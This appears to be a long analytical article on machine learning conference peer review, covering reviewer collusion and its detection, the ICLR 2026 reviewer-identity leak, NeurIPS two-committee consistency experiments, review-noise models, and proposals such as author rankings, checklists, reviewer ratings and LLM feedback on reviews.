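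The algorithms look for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often. Even when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An algorithm that named ten people, five of them colluders, would score 33%.

Colluders who bid more cautiously could escape all the detection algorithms and still be assigned to review up to 30% of one another's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Up to 54% of colluders in the first dataset and 35% in the second could get at least one of their own papers reviewed by another member of the ring.

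Detection could still work better than these results suggest. The algorithms could not use text similarity, which might show that a reviewer was bidding far outside their field. The rings were also artificial, because there are no reliable data on how real colluders bid.

False accusations would be a problem even for a much better detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a conference's 20,000 reviewers collude, and a detector flags 80% of them but only 1% of honest reviewers. It would flag 80 colluders and 199 honest reviewers. A conference could reasonably use such a list to block assignments or begin an investigation, but not to punish anyone.

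### Penalties

NeurIPS 2026 can remove colluders from the reviewing system, reject all their papers under consideration, tell their employers, share their names with related conferences and sanction them at future NeurIPS conferences. The accused can respond first, and the program chairs then quickly make a final decision.

ICML can reject every submission by someone who colludes, creates a fake identity, declares unsubstantiated conflicts of interest or tries to discover who reviewed a paper. It also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules, and other conferences and journals can request that list.

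Agarwal and colleagues explain that if a paper involves collusion, ICML 2026 may reject all papers by any of that paper's authors, whether or not they knew. If a student colludes over one of 12 papers that list the group leader as an author, the conference could reject all 12. This gives group leaders a strong reason to supervise their students, but other students can lose papers that had nothing to do with the collusion.

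How well such penalties deter people depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an author has four papers, each with a 27% chance of acceptance, and can expect 1.08 acceptances. Collusion would raise this to 1.38, but the conference rejects all four papers if it finds out. If $d$ is the chance of getting caught, colluding pays when

$$(1-d) \times 1.38 > 1.08,$$

or when $d$ is below about 22%. If randomized assignment halves the gain to 0.15, colluding pays only when $d$ is below about 12%. Bans and reports to employers lower the threshold further. This invented calculation ignores conscience, but it suggests that randomization and penalties work better together, since detection is so unreliable.

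### The exposure of reviewers at ICLR 2026

The leak at ICLR 2026 let colluders look up who had reviewed a paper, so they no longer needed to influence the assignment. ICLR's workflow chair reported the flaw to OpenReview at 10:09 a.m. Eastern time on November 27, 2025. OpenReview staff acknowledged the report three minutes later, according to an OpenReview statement quoted in Atoms' *openreview leak 2025*. They fixed the flaw in about an hour, according to ICLR, but somebody had already collected the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total.

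An hour after the fix, ICLR learned that the data were circulating online. The next morning it found that one person had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers. Some of the harassment came from people who were neither authors nor reviewers, and who also offered reviewers bribes.

The organisers had received reports that people might have known of the flaw since November 11, so an author could have put pressure on a reviewer at any point in the discussion. The organisers could not tell whether a higher score reflected a good rebuttal or a bribe, so they rolled back every score and the text of the reviews. Starting again with new reviewers would have been safer, but they judged that it would create an unreasonable amount of work and disrupt other conferences.

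Replacing the area chairs meant that anyone with the leaked data would no longer know whom to approach. The new area chairs got extra time and worked in groups of three so they could consult each other on difficult cases.

The rollback also erased honest changes. If a rebuttal had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score from 4 to 6, the score went back to 4. ICLR later reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. But the overall figures could be similar even if many decisions on individual papers were wrong.

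OpenReview banned the person who released the names. ICLR banned the members of its community whom it found guilty of collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. But many cases involved people outside that community.

The flaw affected other conferences on the site too. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) said the effect on its papers was very minor because reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews. ACL warned that anyone who used the leaked names could face rejection and a multi-year ban. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* also promised to act against anyone who exploited or shared them.

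## How often would a second set of reviewers decide the same?

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Researchers have since tried to estimate this disagreement from public scores alone, and the newest estimates suggest that ICLR's first-round scores have become less consistent every year since 2023.

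### Two committees for one paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same subjects. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecasting contest was about 30%.

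The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers and published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. They did not tell the committees that a second copy existed.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
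| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of an accepted list that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The chance figures assume that each committee accepts the same proportion of papers as before but picks them at random.

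Disagreement on 23% of papers can change half of the accepted list because most papers are rejections that nobody disputes. Suppose the committees disagree on a share $d$ of all papers and each accepts a share $a$. Every disputed paper is on exactly one of the two accepted lists, so the share of a list that would change is

$$\frac{d}{2a} = \frac{0.230}{2 \times 0.227} = 51\%.$$

Many of the disputes in 2021 were close calls. Area chairs could mark a paper as one they would not mind moving up or down, and counting these cases as agreement lowers the disagreement to 16%. The program chairs later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers. They called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's in 7%.

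Other disagreements were more serious. The two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

The committees agreed least about which papers deserved talks and other honours. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common. The program chairs therefore warned that a more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions.

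Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Some authors wrote a proper rebuttal only for the copy with the better scores, which may have increased disagreement. Because the 2014 sample was small, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could have been anywhere from about 38% to 64%. The two experiments show no sign that decisions became noisier as NeurIPS grew, but they don't rule out a moderate change.

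### Did the scores predict later citations?

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference that accepts the papers with the most references, where a second committee would choose exactly the same ones.

To check whether the 2014 reviewers had recognised good work, they counted each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

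Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. The first conclusion rests on a weak correlation. The second is also less certain than it sounds, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range makes any link between scores and citations harder to detect. Citations also partly reflect attention rather than merit.

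The reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later readers more likely to cite the paper.

### The arithmetic of review noise

Conferences rarely assign a paper to a second set of reviewers, but the spread of ordinary scores also gives some evidence of consistency. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into the reviewers' shared view of a paper, each reviewer's general harshness, and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, about half of the remaining variation came from personal opinion.

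A simpler version ignores differences in harshness. Suppose a reviewer's score is the paper's quality plus an error:

$$x = s + e.$$

Quality $s$ has variance 1 across papers, and the error $e$ has variance $n$, which is the review noise. "Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers would agree on, including any shared prejudice.

Two reviews of a paper have only $s$ in common, so their correlation is

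$$\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

Averaging $k$ independent reviews divides the variance of the error by $k$. If two separate panels of $k$ reviewers judge the same papers, their average scores therefore correlate

$$\frac{1}{1+n/k} = \frac{k}{k+n}.$$

This number is the reliability of the average. The table gives it for the lowest and highest noise in recent estimates for ICLR.

| Reviews per paper | Reliability at $n = 2.73$ (ICLR 2023) | Reliability at $n = 4.21$ (ICLR 2027) |
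|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a conference needs $k = 4n$ reviews per paper, or 17 at the 2027 noise level. The 40,458 papers with public ratings at ICLR 2027 would need about 688,000 reviews. At three hours each, these would take more than 1,000 working years.

### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the noise by fitting this model to ICLR's public first-round ratings, allowing for reviewers having to choose from a few fixed scores. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating, and reran it with new reviewers.

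| ICLR edition | Papers with ratings | Review noise | Accepted papers that a rerun accepts again | Papers in the top tenth by quality that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 47% | 25% |

A random choice would repeat 32% of the list. The 2027 figure of 47% is therefore 22% of the way from chance to perfect consistency, compared with 36% in 2023 and 35% for the real committees at NeurIPS 2021. By this measure, ICLR's first-round scores in 2023 were about as consistent as NeurIPS's whole process, and the 2027 scores are clearly less so.

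From 2023 to 2025, when ICLR kept the same rating scale, the variance among one paper's ratings fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. Because the papers had moved closer together, an ordinary difference of opinion more often decided which ones got in. Careless reviewing doesn't fit the data as an explanation, since reviewers differed no more than before.

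Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, while low ratings stayed near a third. Most of the additional papers may have been mediocre, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give an 8, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

ICLR 2027 then made the problem worse with its own rules. It used four rating levels instead of six, and its papers averaged 3.1 reviews by November 6, compared with 3.9 the year before. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that truly ranked in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points from 2026 to 2027. Higher noise accounts for only 0.7 of these points. Fewer reviews account for 2.5 to 3.1 and the coarser rating scale for 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which change is counted first.

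Coarse scales cause ties. About 21% of the simulated 2027 papers averaged exactly 2.33 (two 2s and a 3, for example), which was also the cutoff. The simulation had to choose among them at random, whereas an area chair would read the reviews.

The 47% figure is not a forecast of ICLR's actual decisions, mainly because the simulated conference decides from first-round averages, while the real one holds a discussion and lets area chairs overrule the scores. The model also assumes equal noise for every paper and reviewer, and late reviews may have raised the 2027 count. The rise in noise from 2023 to 2027 is better established than the simulated outcomes, because it comes from the ratings themselves and is well outside the margins of error.

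### Final scores and what discussion does to them

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, reached a more reassuring conclusion by applying a similar model to 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang added a rule for turning scores into decisions and simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust upward trend. With the number of reviewers fixed at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but the increase shrank to 0.21 after Huang included withdrawn papers. Authors had been withdrawing more weak papers, which left a larger share of difficult cases.

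The two studies agree on final scores, which reviewers can change after the rebuttal and discussion. Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the noise of those scores, which was about 1.3 to 1.4 from 2023 to 2025. It is still unclear whether the discussion corrects the growing noise of the first round or only hides it.

Reviewers' ratings move closer together during discussion. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after, excluding withdrawn papers. Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. Low ratings were the most likely to rise. Among papers with one rating well below the others, ICLR accepted 53% when that reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer did not.

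A good rebuttal could produce this pattern by correcting the one reviewer who misunderstood the paper, but so could a reviewer who is tired of arguing. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the second possibility by changing scores according to their starting values, without adding any information about the papers. The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Agreement can therefore rise without better judgment, though the simulation cannot measure how often this happens in practice.

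The best evidence on whether discussion makes reviewers more accurate comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, because its two committees never spoke to each other. If discussion had brought both committees closer to the truth, their scores should also have agreed more. The correlation between their average scores was almost unchanged, at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. The uneven rebuttals may have hidden some improvement. But in an experiment on US grant applications that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less.

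Final scores therefore probably make a conference look more consistent than it is. Huang checked the model against NeurIPS 2021. With four reviewers per paper, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, below the 26.6% observed among papers that received a decision. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the estimate to 25.7%, so overstated agreement among reviewers isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

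Discussions could lead to herding, in which a group follows whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020 with about 1,500 papers and 2,000 reviewers. For a random half of the papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to join later. For the other half, they reversed the order. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two halves, so area chairs can apparently let anyone start. Reviewers might still drift towards their group's average, whoever speaks first.

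### Does a 5 mean the same in every field?

The noise model assumes that a score means the same thing for every paper. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. They sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics and checked whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance across topics.

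Among 2026 papers with scores near 5.0, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6.2 percentage points. Topic still helped to predict acceptance after the researchers accounted for score and year, although the evidence was not overwhelming ($p$ between 0.005 and 0.03, depending on the test).

Xu and colleagues also report that, over all six years, papers scoring near 5.0 had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. The 2026 figure is much less dramatic but a better guide, because this comparison picks the extremes from 55 topics. If each topic had about 75 papers, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 20 points. The comparison also pools different years, so a topic looks favoured if it was popular in a year when 5.0 was a relatively good score.

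It can be fair for papers with equal scores to have unequal chances of acceptance. If reviewers in one field are harsh, an area chair who knows this should accept papers there with lower scores. Xu and colleagues found no support for two simple explanations, that stricter fields have more confident reviewers or that fast-growing fields attract weaker papers. They object mainly that nobody records such adjustments, so outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a preference for fashionable topics.

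A second panel would usually come from the same field as the first, which affects the rerun estimates. If all the reviewers in a field are generous, the noise model counts their generosity as quality. Two panels from that field could then agree perfectly while a third from a neighbouring field rejected half of their choices.

### Getting more from each judgment

Making decisions more reliable by adding reviews takes a lot of work. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to the 2026 number of reviews per paper would add about 50 working years to the 188 already spent on the first round. The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list would rise from 58.5% to only 60.8%. Limits on submissions reduce the work but leave each judgment as noisy as before. Three other proposals are meant to get more information from the same effort.

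**Authors' rankings.** Authors who submit several papers usually have a view on which is best. The isotonic mechanism, which Weijie Su proposed in 2021, uses their ranking to correct the scores. Let $y_i$ be the average review score of the paper that the author ranks in place $i$. The mechanism replaces these scores with the closest set of numbers that respects the author's order:

$$\min_r \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_m.$$

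If an author ranks three papers from best to worst and they receive scores of 5, 6 and 3, the first two scores contradict the ranking. The mechanism changes both to 5.5 and leaves the third at 3.

ICML collected such rankings in 2023 but did not use them in decisions. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrections reduced the squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who had 17 papers each. Critics called this unfair to junior researchers, who have fewer papers to rank. Su and colleagues answer that splitting long rankings by topic makes the benefits more even and still cuts the error by about 21%. Only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author.

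The bigger problem is that authors may rank their papers dishonestly once rankings affect decisions. Suppose a conference accepts papers with a score of at least 6, and an author expects scores of 7 for a strong paper and 5.2 for a weak one. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and only the strong paper is accepted. If the author ranks the weak paper first, the mechanism gives both papers the average, 6.1, and both are accepted. The mathematical guarantee of honesty assumes that authors value each additional point at least as much as the last, which is false for someone who only wants to clear a threshold. Authors may also rank a paper higher to help a student who needs a publication.

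Su and colleagues therefore propose using large corrections mainly to flag papers for area chairs to look at again. An author would gain less from lying, because no score would change automatically. Two of the researchers helped organise ICML 2026, which has tested rankings that can affect decisions, and they expected to report the results later in the year. Even honest rankings have limits, since co-authors surveyed at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

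Reviewers may disagree partly because they notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms from the two NeurIPS 2021 committees. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would find. The other committee raised only about a third of the points that a given reviewer made.

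Their remedy is a list of questions that a language model answers for every paper before people judge it. To build the list, the software breaks old reviews into separate criticisms, keeps those that a reader could check using only the paper, and groups similar ones. Because very broad questions apply to every paper and very narrow ones almost never recur, the method picks the level of detail at which criticisms from reviewers of the same paper overlap most, compared with those from reviewers of different papers. This gave about 100 questions.

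A shared list can also mislead everyone in the same way. If $V$ is the variance of one reviewer's score and $B$ is the bias that the list introduces, the expected squared error of $k$ reviewers' average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + B^2.$$

More reviewers reduce only the first term, so checklists help small panels most. With three reviewers, a checklist reduced the error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Matching that accuracy without a checklist took about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR. However, all of these reviewers were language models, and the researchers had designed each one to notice only a few issues.

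In a small test, 20 people ranked three NeurIPS papers by quality, and the completed checklist reduced the share of pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 48% to 22%. But 48% is close to what guessing would produce, so the participants knew much less than a competent reviewer and may have just followed the language model's answers. No one has tested whether the checklist also helps experts.

Most conferences give a hopeless paper as many reviews as a borderline one. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a staged process in which an automated check first removes 20% of submissions. Authors then rank short summaries of other people's papers. Each paper gets 20 of these judgments, which take six minutes each. Only the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews.

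If a full review takes two hours, the average cost per submission is

$$0.8 \times 20 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 3 \times 2 = 3.4 \text{ hours},$$

compared with six hours for three full reviews of everything. In a simulation at the 2027 noise, the process accepted 76% of the best quarter of papers. Three full reviews of every paper accepted 57%, even on a finer scale than ICLR's.

The formula for reliability explains most of the gain. At a noise of 4.21, twenty judgments have a reliability of $20/24.21 = 0.83$, twice that of three. This assumes that someone who reads a summary for six minutes judges as well as a reviewer who reads the whole paper, which seems very unlikely. But twenty judgments would be as reliable as three full reviews even if each judgment were nearly seven times as noisy as a full review.

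That margin exists only if the readers make different mistakes. If a summary hides a broken proof, all twenty will miss it, and averaging cannot help. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also share a preference for work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute, which their model cannot measure. They suggest keeping some of the papers that the automated check would have cut, to learn how many were good. A paper that fails before the final stage would normally get feedback but no written review, so its authors would lose the review they get today.

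### Is disagreement a good thing?

Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all disagreement. Every committee makes mistakes, and if all committees make the same ones, some kinds of work will never get published. If committees decide independently, a paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 58% chance of getting into at least one of three.

Larger panels could hurt work that divides experts. Suppose a third of the experts in a field would accept a paper and the rest would reject it. The paper has a 26% chance of winning a majority with three randomly chosen reviewers, but less than an 8% chance with 17. If the minority is right, the larger panel is more likely to make the wrong decision.

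This argument justifies differences in taste, but not a committee's failure to notice an incorrect proof. The NeurIPS 2021 disputes included both. A conference could reduce such errors without reducing differences in taste, for instance by having reviewers check the same verifiable facts and then weigh them as they like. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the committee would combine by an agreed rule. Reviewers could still disagree about whether an idea is exciting, but the rule would set how much that counts towards the decision.

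Random decisions also help weak papers as much as unusual ones, and they harm individual researchers. Suppose many PhD students each submit four equally good papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance. About 24% of the students will have nothing accepted, and 35% will have two or more. An employer who counts papers would see a large difference between students who differ only in luck. Cortes and Lawrence therefore advise against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially early in a career.

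## Are the reviews any good?

Consistent reviews can still be poor, and what counts as a good review depends on who uses it. An area chair needs to know whether the paper is sound and important, while its authors also want to learn how to improve it. There is no definitive assessment of a real submission to compare reviews against, so researchers have asked people to rate reviews, measured features of the reviews' text, or planted errors in papers to see which reviewers notice them.

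### How reliable are ratings of reviews?

Most studies of review quality ask area chairs, editors or authors to rate reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested such ratings at NeurIPS 2022, where 7,740 authors, reviewers and area chairs rated 9,870 reviews from 1 to 7. They also judged whether each reviewer had understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the criticisms and given constructive advice.

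The study included a randomized trial on review length. The researchers took ten reviews of ten papers and padded them without adding information. They pasted in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other sections and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed one version or the other, chosen at random, to 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled the papers.

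The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Ratings for coverage rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Area chairs were somewhat less impressed by padding than reviewers, but they still rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher. This bias could partly explain why the novices at ICML 2020 got better ratings than the main pool, since their reviews were about two-thirds longer.

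People also disagree about which reviews are good. When two participants rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, ignoring ties. Choosing at random would produce disagreement half the time, and reviewers comparing papers at NIPS 2016 disagreed 25% to 30% of the time.

Goldberg and colleagues split the variation in ratings much as other researchers have split the variation in paper scores. If the quality that evaluators agree on has variance 1, differences in area chairs' general generosity add 0.46 and their personal opinions of a particular review add 1.47. The noise in one area chair's rating is therefore $n = 1.93$, and its reliability is

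$$\frac{1}{1+1.93} = 0.34.$$

A conference would need about eight area chairs per review to get average ratings with a reliability of 0.8. A trial with thousands of reviews can average out the noise in individual ratings, but not a preference for long reviews if all the area chairs have it.

Authors are also biased towards reviews that favour their paper. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. The authors still rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, even though their ratings had no consequences for anyone.

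All the participants were volunteers. They might take more care if a reviewer's award depended on the rating, but they might also be more tempted to cheat. Ratings do contain some information, though. In an older medical study cited by Goldberg and colleagues, reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

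### Have reviews become worse?

Many researchers are unhappy with the reviews they get. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a worldwide survey of 11,800 researchers in which 98% considered peer review essential but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received. At the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague and superficial criticism.

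In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviews have got worse at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, going back to 2018 for ICLR. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each edition. Because review forms have changed, they had a language model rewrite every review as a list of separate points with the same content. They then assessed three qualities, using two measures for each.

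| Quality | Simpler measure | Measure that relies on a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Length in characters | Number of separate points in the summary, strengths and weaknesses |
| Usefulness to authors | Number of sentences that request a change or an answer | How easily authors could act on each criticism, from 1 to 5 |
| Grounding | Number of explicit references to a section, figure, page or line | How clearly each criticism refers to a specific part of the paper, from 1 to 5 |

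A typical review had 11 points, four or five requests and two or three explicit references. Kuznetsov and colleagues scaled each of the six measures from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The lowest-scoring review, from ICLR 2019, consisted of a favourable rating and the words "I will add it tomorrow", but the reviewer never added it. The highest-scoring review was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship.

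The median score did not fall consistently at any of the three venues. It rose significantly at ICLR 2021, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, though possibly by too little to matter. The worst tenth of reviews did not get steadily worse either.

The combined score agrees fairly well with human judgment. On 100 reviews, it correlated with people's overall ratings at about 0.6 for one set of ratings and between 0.5 and 0.8 for another. But people prefer long reviews, and length is one of the score's six measures, so some of this agreement may come from a shared bias toward length.

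None of the measures shows whether a criticism is true. Suppose one reviewer points out in two sentences that the authors trained their model on the test data, which invalidates the main result. Another asks for ten unnecessary experiments and cites a line number for each. The second review would score higher on length, number of points, requests and explicit references, although an area chair needs the first. The measures also don't cover whether a reviewer's requests are feasible or whether the text justifies the reviewer's score.

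The data may also be missing the worst reviews, because NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review publish reviews mainly for accepted papers and participants can often choose whether to release them. At ICLR, which publishes all its reviews, accepted papers had only slightly better reviews than rejected ones (0.24 compared with 0.23). Reviews at the other two venues may also have been better before 2021, but those earlier reviews are not public.

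Language models could also hide a decline. A chatbot can easily produce a long review with many specific requests and references to sections. If reviewers now put in less effort and use chatbots to write more of the review, the six measures could stay the same or even rise. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of AI assistance.

Complaints could multiply even if the average review were as good as ever. If 12.9% of reviews are poor and they fall on papers at random, a paper with four reviews has a

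$$1 - 0.871^4 = 42\%$$

chance of getting at least one. ICLR had about 45,000 reviews in 2025 and 125,000 by early November in its 2027 round. At the same rate, the number of poor reviews would have grown from about 5,800 to 16,100. Social media would then show nearly three times as many bad reviews without any change in the typical one. The ratings from ICLR point the same way, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023.

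The evidence therefore suggests there has been no steep decline in how thorough and specific reviews look, but it cannot show whether reviewers have become worse at judging papers.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Researchers can test peer review by planting an error in a paper and checking whether reviewers find it. Kim and colleagues cite a survey by Nihar Shah that describes such a test at a major machine learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could identify certain flaws.

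With one success in 79, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. At that rate, four reviewers working independently would all miss the flaw about three times in four. At the observed rate, they would all miss it 95% of the time. These figures depend heavily on how well the experimenters hid the flaw, so they are not estimates for errors in general. They do show that a paper can receive several conscientious-looking reviews and still contain a serious mistake.

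Conferences don't ask reviewers to check everything. ICML 2026 expected them to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, which often contain the full proofs. Reviewers may also find different problems in the same paper. In one case at NeurIPS 2021, one of the two committees found an incorrect proof that the other had missed.

According to Kim and colleagues, Shah found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and objective signs of a good review, such as specific feedback and the absence of false claims. This weakens the evidence from studies of reviewer matching that judged quality by reviewers' ratings of themselves.

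### Should authors rate their reviewers?

In 2024, ten of 14 major AI conferences publicly listed their best reviewers, but only four offered compensation, typically free registration. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, argue that reviewers have too little reason to do well, because a careless review hurts the authors but has no consequences for the reviewer. They propose letting authors rate every review and giving good reviewers credentials that help their careers. The paper won an outstanding position paper award at ICML 2025.

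Authors' preference for favourable reviews is an obvious problem. Suppose two reviewers write equally good reviews of five papers each. One recommends acceptance four times and the other only once. If authors rated them as they did at NeurIPS 2022, the lenient reviewer's average would be higher by

$$\frac{4-1}{5} \times 1.4 = 0.84 \text{ points}.$$

In the same data, review quality had a standard deviation of 0.76 points, counting only the quality that evaluators agreed on. Leniency would therefore help a reviewer about as much as writing a clearly better review. Averaging over more papers would not remove this advantage.

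As a safeguard, Kim, Lee and Lee propose releasing each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, strengths and clarifying questions, and rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would see the weaknesses and scores only after submitting this rating, which they could not then change. The normal rebuttal would follow. Area chairs would see the rating alongside the reviewer's average across other papers, which should limit the influence of one angry author.

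The conference would also show authors a review labelled as written by a language model, so that they could recognise and flag reviewers who had copied from such a model. Reviewers with repeated flags or consistently low ratings could lose the right to review or submit.

Reviewers whose ratings put them in the top 10% or top 30% would earn badges they could display on OpenReview and Google Scholar. Kim, Lee and Lee also suggest a "reviewer impact score", calculated from the later citations of the papers someone reviewed, as if the reviewer had written them.

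Hiding the scores should reduce the authors' bias, but they may still guess the verdict, because a reviewer who lists only one minor strength probably wants to reject the paper. Reviewers could also learn to write flattering first parts. Jaeho Kim acknowledged "strong potential for gaming by reviewers" in AIhub's *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025). The proposal limits the length of the first part, which would at least prevent padding.

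A more basic problem is that authors would rate the part of the review that matters least for the decision. A reviewer could earn a badge by summarising a paper well and then rejecting it for baseless reasons, while one who finds a fatal error would get no credit for it, because the error would appear in the second part. The impact score has a similar fault, since a reviewer gains nothing by stopping a bad paper and may score well just because the matching software assigned them a paper that became famous.

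Opponents also worry that fewer people would agree to review if authors graded them. Kim, Lee and Lee reply that the rewards would attract reviewers, and recommend trying the system at workshops or small tracks first. Their evidence that badges motivate people comes from education. ICML has chosen a simpler reward that doesn't depend on authors' ratings. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it gave the best 25% of its 2026 reviewers free registration.

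### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

A conference can help reviewers improve their reviews before the authors see them, instead of rating the reviewers afterwards. Thakkar and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 with a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model wrote suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed trivial or inaccurate ones and a fifth formatted the result. The system was not meant to add new criticisms of the paper.

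The researchers randomly selected half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. About an hour after submitting a selected review, the reviewer usually received three or four private suggestions from the system and could ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a paper's method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged the paper's existing results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

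Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. On average, selected reviews grew by 14 words more than the others. Authors' rebuttals to selected reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

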